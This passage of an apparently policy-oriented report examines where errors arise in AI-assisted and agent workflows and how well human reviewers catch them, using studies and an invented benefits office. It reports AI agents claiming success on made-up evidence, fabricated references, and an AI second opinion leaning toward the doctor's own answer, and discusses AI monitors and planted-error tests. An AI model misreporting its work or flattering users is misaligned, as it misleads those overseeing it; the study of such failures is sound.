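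In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error came from mishandling available information rather than from a lack of skill. The agent ignored, forgot or misread the information it needed, or never checked an assumption against it. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common single cause, at 31%.

The study also shows how a late error can draw attention away from an early one. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. Most of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. A reviewer who spotted the fabrication would have found a serious error, but to repair the work, someone would still have had to find the wrong assumption from step 7.

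*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that search for information and write reports. It tests six of them on questions chosen to expose their weaknesses and attributes their failures largely to fabrications that spread through the run.

### Errors that reached the public

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less precise about where errors start, but it shows what happens when nobody catches them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, allowing more than one kind per incident. In 152 incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 224 (32%), people couldn't tell where information came from or whether a human had checked it.

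Two of the incidents show different ways an error can spread. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified the errors after publication. In the other incident, one mistake affected many separate pieces of work, as an outdated savings limit would. Lovable's app-building agent wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

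In 114 of the 152 incidents with undetected errors, a person was directing the work or taking part at each step, so even this much involvement doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an error. This doesn't mean that human involvement makes detection worse, because most of the incidents overall involved this kind of AI use.

As with Charlotin's database of court cases, the counts don't measure how often AI fails. A strange or expensive failure is also more likely to make the news than a wrongly refused allowance. The taxonomy doesn't record the stage at which each error began, so we can't use it to tell whether research or drafting is more dangerous.

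### Cases where later steps go wrong more often

One study, however, is good support for a stage-based rule that requires review of decisions but not searches. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 runs by research agents into segments and labeled the harmful errors in each, with experts making the final judgments. Searching was common but had a relatively low error rate per segment, while making decisions and finalizing the answer had much higher rates.

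Two details weaken that support. First, a segment counts as an error if it introduces a mistaken claim, relies on one or puts one into the final answer. If an agent finds the wrong savings limit, applies it and then repeats it in its conclusion, all three segments count as errors, so some of the late errors may have early origins. Second, errors about which possible answers to consider were less common than gaps in evidence, but runs that contained them were more likely to fail. These errors were concentrated in searching.

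*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured mistakes in each component of several research systems. In one system, AI-Q, the coordinating agent made mistakes in 30.9% of the sampled cases, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agent below it. The coordinating agent acts later in the workflow, but it may have done better simply because it ran on a stronger model. The search component had a mistake rate of 3.8% when it extracted short passages and 62.0% when it combined several documents into a summary. These two rates use different units, so the gap between them is large but inexact. A rule that exempted "search" from oversight would exempt both the passages and the summaries.

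The clearest counterexample is *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which used a chain of language models to process peer reviews of scientific papers. One model sorted each reviewer's comments by topic, and other models judged who was right when an author disputed a comment. PhD students checked the results for 50 papers. Only 15.73% of the words affected by wrong final judgments came from entries that the first model had sorted incorrectly. In a second chain, which judged disputes between reviewers, the figure was 3.17%, although that chain contained only two entries with earlier faults. Most of the wrong judgments were therefore new errors made on correctly prepared material.

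Early faults still did damage when they occurred. In the first chain, 31.41% of judgments were wrong after correct sorting, compared with 47.45% after faulty sorting. Deng and colleagues caution that difficult papers may explain part of this difference by causing trouble at both steps. The share of errors linked to early faults was low mainly because such faults were rare, affecting about 11% of the words. If they had affected half of the words and the two error rates had stayed the same, they would have accounted for about 60% of the errors.

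An office can't assume that its errors are divided among the stages as they were in someone else's study. A benefits office with an excellent legal database but vague eligibility rules may find that most of its errors arise in the decision, while one with clear rules and a poor search tool may find that most arise in the search.

### When an error stays local

Many early errors do no lasting harm. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, while in the failed runs they did so before recovery became impossible only 37% of the time. Successful recoveries were quick, with a median of five steps.

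Programming gives agents unusually clear signs of error, such as a failed command or test, but a refusal letter that quotes the wrong savings limit produces no error message. An early error is therefore less likely to spread if a later step checks the work against something that doesn't depend on that error. If the officer's payment system held the current limit and rejected any other figure, the outdated search result would go no further.

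Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a simple model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, only about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If an error has a 25% chance of being corrected at each step, about 60% of runs avoid it. The percentages are invented, but they show how frequent correction can keep many runs from failing even when new errors keep occurring.

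Errors can also stay local if the record shows where each piece of information came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts pipelines, in which a fault contaminates later steps, with shared systems that keep each item's source and status attached. In the benefits file, marking the savings limit "from last year's page, not verified" gives later readers a reason to check a figure they might otherwise take as established fact.

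Other errors don't spread because nothing relies on them. Misspelling the applicant's street name in the summary won't affect whether she qualifies, but misstating how many days a week she needs help could decide the claim. Both errors entered at the summarizing stage, so we can't distinguish them by stage alone.

Omissions are especially hard to contain because they rarely leave any sign that something is wrong. *PARIS* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing research literature, notes that a record missed during the search can't be recovered when the review is written. The later steps might be flawless and the conclusion still wrong, as with the blood pressure review that never included Trial E.

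### Counting the errors that survive

A rule-maker can combine the number of errors at each stage with the strength of the checks that follow:

**Surviving errors = the sum, over all stages, of (errors introduced at that stage × share missed by every later check)**

For example, if AI introduces 40 research errors and a later check misses 80% of them, 32 survive. Adding a second check that misses 20% of the remaining errors would reduce that to 6.4 on average. This method counts each error once, at the stage where it entered, even if five later documents repeat it.

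Suppose, using invented figures, that an office processes 1,000 files and AI introduces 100 errors: 40 in research, 30 in summaries, 20 in drafts and 10 in decisions. A final reviewer who reads only the finished letter catches 80% of the drafting and decision errors but 20% of the research and summary errors, because most of those look reasonable in the letter. A separate source check before drafting catches 80% of the research and summary errors and none of the later ones.

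| Stage | Errors introduced | Left after final review | Left after source check | Left after both | Left if the final reviewer opens the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 40 | 32 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Summarizing | 30 | 24 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Drafting | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Deciding | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **62** | **44** | **17.2** | **20** |

The last column assumes that a final reviewer with access to the sources catches 80% of every kind of error. That reviewer checks the work at the same stage as the first one but leaves 20 errors instead of 62, so access to the sources can matter more than the position of the check.

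A stage-based rule could do worse than any of these options. Suppose the office uses AI for research and summaries, while officers write the letters and make the decisions. A rule that requires review only when AI drafts or decides would require no check on the 70 early errors. Officers may catch some of them, but only by opening the original papers.

Whether source checking or final review leaves fewer errors depends on where the errors begin. With these catch rates, source checking does better if more than about 57% of errors come from research and summaries, and final review does better below that share. In an office that resembled the first chain in *CoCoReviewBench*, where most errors arose in the final judgment, checking only the sources would be a mistake.

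The figure of 17.2 also assumes that the two checks miss errors independently. If the final reviewer caught exactly the research and summary errors that the source check had missed, only 6 errors would remain. If the final reviewer caught only errors that the source check had already found, 20 would remain, the same as with one reviewer who opened the sources. The second possibility is a danger if both reviewers trust the same outdated page.

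Shared causes also affect how many errors a reviewer catches. The 40 research errors might be separate mistakes, or might all come from one wrong savings limit. If they share that cause, a reviewer who knows the new limit could catch all 40, and one who doesn't might catch none. The better remedy would be to correct the page with the wrong limit, as with Amazon's outdated wiki. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a wrongful refusal counts no more than a wrong date in a letter.

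Two findings from the agent studies support giving the checker more to look at, although neither study tested people. Wang and colleagues judged that in 74% of their failed runs, an independent checker could have found the error by reading the evidence the agents had left unused. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a checker, so we don't know how many of these errors it would have caught. Zhao and colleagues tested an AI monitor on partly completed coding runs. It recognized 18% of the cases that were already beyond recovery when given only the name of the task, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. Even with the requirements, the monitor missed most of these cases, so an office shouldn't assume a catch rate of 80% just because its reviewers can open the file.

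## Checking whether a reviewer can catch the error

Stage-based rules usually rely on a person at the end to correct earlier mistakes, but few offices know how often that person succeeds. They can find out by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers remove. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

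PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports a study in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

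At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An office that treats an edit as proof of review would have counted those doctors as careful. In California, providers don't have to tell patients about AI if they review the message, so all of these messages could have gone out without a notice.

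The study is small, so although 13 misses out of 20 is 65%, the true rate for similar doctors could plausibly be between about 41% and 85%. The doctors didn't know the patients, and a bad reply wouldn't have hurt anyone. No group wrote replies without AI, so the study can't show whether the drafts made mistakes more likely. Real inboxes also differ. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts AI wrote for them. Biro's results are good evidence that experienced doctors can overlook dangerous errors in AI drafts, but they can't reliably show how often this happens at work.

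### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers sometimes miss an error because the source they need isn't in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. The benefits officer can check the letter's arithmetic in seconds, but to check the savings limit she has to leave the file and find the official page. A missing source can't be the whole explanation, though, because Biro's doctors had the patient's message next to the draft.

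Fluent text may also persuade people. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made over-reliance more common, with a moderate effect (partial eta squared of 0.086). Highlighting the relevant passages had no detectable effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of good prose from that of a good argument, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes people more likely to defer.

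People can adopt an AI's framing even when its output contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A benefits officer who starts from a refusal drafted by an AI runs the same risk.

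Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's advice unaltered, and half received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, although consulting the advice was optional.

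Reviewers are also often short of time. The review *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-written note, or more than an hour for 15 patients. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that among 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 41% correct nearly every note and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. People who approve one request after another may also stop paying attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

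Finally, errors are usually rare, which may make reviewers less vigilant. Biro's team suspected that the 14 sound drafts had this effect on the doctors, and a working tool should do better than 14 sound drafts out of 18. If the benefits assistant makes a serious error in one file out of 50, an officer who handles ten files a day will see one about once a week. She may well catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did. A more accurate assistant could still be safer overall. If errors fell from 20 per 100 files to two, and the officer's catch rate fell from 50% to 25%, the number of errors she missed would drop from ten to 1.5 per 100 files.

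### People checking the work of agents

When an agent has done a whole task, the reviewer has to judge the process as well as the result. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to decide whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. In half of the 46 sessions, participants saw the usual chat, with the agent's progress and final output. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of every step the agent had taken.

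Participants judged the work correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and in 15 of 23 with it, though how much the diagram helped depended on the error.

| Error | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sent to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A third spreadsheet never filled in | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| A made-up location in a CV accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
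| Old customer reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

A missing step left a visible gap in the diagram, and one participant noticed that a third branch was missing. The made-up location left no gap because the agent had performed the right step on bad content, so the participant had to doubt the content. Even with the diagram, 8 of 23 sessions ended in a wrong judgment.

How participants checked the material mattered at least as much as what they could see. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the job was done. Participants who compared sources with each other, such as the original request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have been more likely to make comparisons, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Every task in the study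 also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

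In the second study, participants who approved wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked "reasonable". A step in a sensible plan can be carried out badly, and a summary of the plan won't show the mistake. So the team built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. In a third study, they compared this display with the ordinary one by having 12 people judge eight answers each, half of them wrong.

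With the new display, people found errors in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their confidence also rose, most of all when they approved a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Overall accuracy went from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48 (Hedges' g of 0.18, which is below the usual threshold for even a small effect). The averages published for each kind of answer imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers, so for a rule meant to stop errors, the new display's only benefit was speed.

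### Whether the person or the AI should go first

If an AI's proposal shapes how people see a case, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see the proposal. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors who worked through difficult diagnoses. One group saw the AI's opinion before answering. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

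Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favor of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

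This doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was usually right and scored slightly higher alone than either group of doctors did with its help, so doctors who relied on it did better. The researchers planted no errors. We can therefore learn little from their result about which order helps a reviewer catch the occasional bad proposal, which is the purpose of a review duty.

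Deciding first also leaves a record. After seeing the AI's opinion, doctors who had already answered improved their score on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A benefits office could keep the same count for its officers, but they would have to read all 38 pages before opening the summary.

When the trial used AI for the second opinion, the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI seemed to lean towards those answers despite instructions to analyze the case independently first. An office that wants an independent check from an AI shouldn't show it the officer's conclusion.

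### Putting the sources in front of the reviewer

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which only 10% to 28% of participants clicked through to an AI's sources. In a new experiment, Warren's team asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The team put two documents of evidence for each claim on the same screen, one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

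They still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, along with 73% of the correct ones. No group worked without the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. It does show that people can open a source and still miss an error. It also suggests that explanations can discourage checking. Of the people who saw only the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation (a medium effect size of about 0.6). People who saw an explanation accepted wrong verdicts about as often as those who didn't.

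A preregistered experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had a similar result. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI's advice, but had no detectable effect on how well they told good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A high override rate can therefore look like strict oversight even when most of the overrides are mistakes.

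### Reviews that worked

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) improved doctors' performance by telling them which cases to be suspicious of. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have helped by directing the doctors' limited attention to the likely errors. It would have failed if the other models had shared ChatGPT's mistake. As *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, a second reader adds safety only if it fails on different cases from the first.

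Specialists can also do well at catching errors when they have something to compare the output with. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's answers, such as a heart scan finding that wasn't in the scan report. They identified most of the fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the AI's help. *For the record* reports an even larger effect for speech recognition notes, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong in its sentence, but the paper warns that omissions may be harder to find.

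*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors didn't copy the AI's thinking wholesale. But the comparison wasn't designed to show whether doctors would notice a wrong report.

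### What a rule has to specify

The participant who counted the rows in a spreadsheet and the one who compared them with the original request would both satisfy a rule that only requires "human review." The rule would exclude the first only if it specified what the reviewer must open and compare. For the benefits file, those requirements depend on the error.

| Error | What the officer opens | What the officer compares |
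|---|---|---|
| Last year's savings limit | The current official rule | The limit and its date with the figure in the letter |
| The specialist's letter left out | The list of documents received, then any that the summary doesn't cite | The evidence in them with the reasons for refusal |
| "On good days" dropped from the doctor's statement | The doctor's report | The full sentence with the summary's version |
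| Refusal although she needs help on four days out of seven | The rule and the evidence, before the AI's proposal | The officer's own answer with the AI's |

Reviewers also need enough time to follow the rule. At two minutes a page, reading all 38 pages takes 76 minutes, while six comparisons of two minutes each take 12. An office that allows five minutes per file has in practice chosen a final review, even if its rule requires a source check.

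However, time spent is weak evidence that a review was good. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, people using the ordinary display took 271 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an answer and 252 when they wrongly approved one. With the new display, the two groups took almost the same time. A reviewer could spend an hour on a 38-page file and still miss the error, although a record of only 40 seconds does show that nobody read it.

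### Measuring the catch rate

Offices can plant errors just as researchers do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI agents in their own research. The companies would measure what share of the planted flaws gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and how much time passes between an agent's action and the repair. The idea has a precedent in American medical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions.

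The benefits office could copy closed files, put one error into each and mix them into the officers' normal queue, making sure that no letters are sent out on these copies. It could also log which documents each officer opens. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this design to test an AI reviewer on financial briefs. Some briefs contain one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or another company, and the software counts how many source lines the reviewer looks up. The office's log would help distinguish officers who never opened the source from those who opened it and missed the error. Better access to sources may help the first group but not the second.

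A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often officers catch errors. If they catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. An overall rate can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose 15 of the 30 errors were misspelled names, all of which officers caught, and 15 were letters missing from the file, of which they caught nine. The catch rate for the errors that could cost someone their allowance is then 60%. The office should also count how many error-free files officers send back, because otherwise an officer who rejected every file would get a perfect score.

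Officers who know that tests are under way will probably be more alert than usual. That is useful if the tests are permanent, but a one-week test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planted errors also cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking the defects that surface later, including how severe they were, how long they took to find and what kind of review the work had received. For the benefits office, the obvious source of this data is successful appeals, although many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

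Tests are just as necessary when the reviewer is an AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The worst AI system caught 30 and the best caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. He didn't measure false alarms.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix it. People may not share it, since Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. An office might therefore use AI to look for wrong statements and ask its officers to look for missing evidence. But the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of either kind of error, so the office would first need to test its officers on documents with deliberate omissions.

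## Choosing between the stage and other triggers

An office that has measured how often its reviewers catch errors still has to decide which work they should review. Many rule-makers base this choice on the stage at which AI was used. This approach has advantages, some of which hold even though errors often start early in the workflow and reviewers often miss them.

### The practical case for stages

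A stage-based rule is easy to follow. The benefits officer knows whether she asked the assistant to draft a letter, but she can't know how likely an error in its summary is to change the outcome. She can apply the rule in seconds, and her manager can check later whether she did. The rule can be harder to apply when one tool, such as an agent, does several tasks at once.

Supporters can reply that every trigger has unclear cases, and that "serious harm" has more of them than "drafting". They could also apply the strictest duty whenever a tool combines tasks. That works as long as such tools are rare. If the office uses an agent for every claim, every claim gets the strictest duty, and the rule no longer helps the office decide which claims to review most closely.

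Stage-based rules also spare harmless uses. Few people would want an officer to file a declaration each time software corrects a comma. But clerical-sounding tasks have caused serious errors, as when Copilot formatted the references for the retracted commentary in PNAS. Any exemption will let some errors through, so the rule-maker has to ask how many there are and how long it would take to find them. Suppose AI formats 1,000 documents and introduces errors into two. A second person who spent ten minutes checking each document would need 167 hours to find at most those two. In the same time, that person could read about 130 benefits files in full. This is a good reason to exempt formatting from a second person's review, provided the office has some evidence that errors are that rare. The author would still have to compare the versions before and after formatting.

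The last practical argument is that reviewers are scarce, and their time is better used on a refusal letter that is about to affect somebody than on searches and drafts, many of which come to nothing. A review just before the letter goes out can also cover every earlier step, including those done by people. But a reviewer who sees only the letter misses most early errors, as in the invented office, where a final review missed 62 of 100 errors.

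Supporters can accept this and keep the late trigger. The stage would determine when the review happens, and a separate instruction would specify what the reviewer should open. This version is much better, but supporters would have to give up the claim that early work needs no checking. It also wastes time when many files share one error. Checking the savings limit once in the database takes a few minutes, while checking it in 400 letters at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours.

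### Aims other than preventing errors

Some stage-based rules would make sense even if AI never made a mistake. A court may want a witness's own words. A person who is refused an allowance may feel entitled to a decision by someone who can listen, reconsider and answer for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), includes unfair, degrading and privacy-violating outcomes among the risks of AI, alongside technical failures.

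Requiring a human decision can lead to more wrongful refusals. Suppose officers wrongly refuse six of every 100 qualified applicants and the AI wrongly refuses three. Insisting on an officer would then deny the allowance to three more qualified people in every 100, most of whom would probably prefer the money. One answer is to let applicants choose the AI's decision and keep the right to have an officer decide the claim afresh. A witness can't give up the rule about her own words in the same way, because it protects the judge and the other side as well as her.

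It is also doubtful that a stage-based rule delivers the human judgment it promises. If the officer signs a refusal that the AI proposed, the applicant may have received only a human signature. The rule-maker could require the officer to reach her own decision before she opens the AI's proposal. Such a rule would still rightly depend on the stage, because the order of the steps determines whether the applicant gets a person's judgment. It would have to cover the summary too, since an officer can't properly judge the claim without seeing the applicant's best evidence.

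Rule-makers can ask whether they would drop a rule if AI made fewer errors than people. If so, the rule's purpose is accuracy, and the stage is only a rough guide to where errors do harm. Otherwise, the stage may be the right trigger. Privacy rules are an exception. Their trigger should be the kind of data, because the harm doesn't depend on the task. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot has exposed it whether she asked for a summary or a spelling check, and no later review can undo that.

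### Four other triggers

| Trigger | What the office must know | What it misses | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | The worst likely result, and whether anyone could undo it in time | Small harms repeated many times | Call a refusal "provisional", or split a large decision into small ones |
| Material influence on the outcome | What the officer would have decided without the AI | Errors that confirm what the officer already believed | Add a token human step and call the AI's output advice |
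| Cheap check against a source | Whether a reliable source exists, and what a comparison costs | Omissions, outdated sources and poor judgment | Write so vaguely that there is nothing to check |
| A named person answerable for the work | Who that person is | Errors that the person can't detect | Name someone without the time or power to refuse |

Severity is the natural trigger if the aim is to prevent harm, and it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to AI use. Whether the office can reverse a mistake matters as much as how large the mistake is. If the office wrongly awards the allowance, it can stop the payments next month. It can also pay arrears when an applicant successfully appeals a wrongful refusal, but the applicant will have spent those months without help.

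Severity doesn't show how likely an error is, so an office could spend all its reviewers' time on serious decisions that the AI handles well. It could also overlook a confusing letter that wastes ten minutes each for 30,000 people, or 5,000 hours in total. Anyone who wants to avoid a review has a reason to call their work low-risk, so someone else should assign the risk level.

Material influence, the EU's general test for exempt systems, reflects the AI's actual role better than a task's name does. But applying it requires comparing the actual decision with the one that would have been made without the AI. If officers answered some claims before seeing the AI's proposal, the office could count how often they changed their minds, but not how many changes were improvements. Influence can also be slight when the error is serious, as with the false West Ham match.

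A quick check can be worth requiring even when the possible harm is small. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, so there is little reason to excuse anyone from it. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) makes the related argument that safety-critical work should have its required evidence set separately for each unit of work, because a policy of reviewing everything doesn't by itself record what someone checked or against which specification. Automatic checks suit some units, human judgment suits others, and some should involve no AI at all.

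In a trial on part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing, an AI wrote the program that produced the part's shape. The shape entered the analysis only after passing 23 automatic checks. Some of the calculated stresses looked favorable, but there wasn't enough evidence that a finer calculation would give the same figures. Tan's procedure therefore left the criteria based on those stresses to an engineer's judgment instead of passing them. The trial was a single case run by Tan, so it shows how the method works but not how many errors it prevents.

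In the benefits file, software can likewise compare the savings limit in every letter with the official figure, but nobody can settle by comparison whether help on "bad days" amounts to help on most days. A drafter can also avoid checks by making fewer definite claims. For example, "the medical evidence is mixed" gives the officer almost nothing to compare with the papers.

Making a named person answerable works whether or not anyone used AI, so nobody has to detect or declare AI use. That is a great advantage when so few authors disclose it. The main objection is that a name can give a false impression of control. Gaube and colleagues warn that this happens when an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. For example, an officer who signs 100 letters in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

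Even if the named person has enough time, access to the sources and the authority to refuse, she sees one file at a time, so she would miss patterns such as the gender gap that Rickman found. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate oversight of single outputs from oversight of how a system performs across many tasks. The second kind usually needs different people and data.

### How aircraft engineers decide when to rely on a tool

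Safety engineers have long combined severity and checking in one rule. Teams build the software that controls an aircraft using other software, such as programs that generate code or look for faults, and an error in one of these tools could end up in the aircraft. DO-178C, the industry's main standard for aircraft software, determines when a team must qualify a tool, which means showing with documents and tests that it works reliably enough for a particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim as "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool affects.

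A team has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. How demanding the qualification is depends on two things. One is the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. The project's safety assessment sets that level. The other is what an error in the tool could do, which Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out as three criteria:

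- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a check and could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could fail to detect an error, but the team doesn't use it to justify cutting anything else. An example is a program that checks whether code follows the house style.

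The resulting tool qualification level (TQL) ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The levels below appear in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
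| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at the top two levels because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors. A team that invokes criterion 2 in effect removes one of those checks (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*). A benefits office would also remove a check if it bought an AI checker and then stopped its monthly audit of refusals.

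A team that verifies a tool's output doesn't have to qualify the tool, but it gets less benefit from using it. A team with a qualified code generator may be able to skip some later tests, while a team that only checks the generated code has to run them all. Pothon also points out that many tool errors are harmless. If a code generator crashes or writes code that the next program rejects, no faulty software results. The dangerous errors produce output that passes as valid at every later step, such as a fluent but incomplete summary.

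### How carmakers combine impact and detection

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, gives more weight to the chance that someone will notice a tool's error. It has two classes for tool impact (TI). A tool is TI1 if it can't introduce an error or fail to detect one when it malfunctions, and TI2 otherwise. The standard also has three classes for tool error detection (TD), based on how confident the team is that it would prevent or detect the malfunction. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* explains that the TI and TD classes together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). ISO published the current edition of the part on tools in 2018 and is working on a successor.

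| Tool impact | Confidence in preventing or detecting the error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no effect possible) | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 (could introduce or miss an error) | TD1 (high) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD2 (medium) | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | TD3 (anything lower) | TCL3 | Needed |

The same tool can get different ratings for different errors. Reactive Systems makes a testing program that compares two versions of a design. The company rates the error of reporting a difference that doesn't exist TCL1, presumably because an engineer will investigate and find nothing wrong. It rates missing a real difference TCL3. Both errors occur in the same task, so a rule based on the task would treat them the same.

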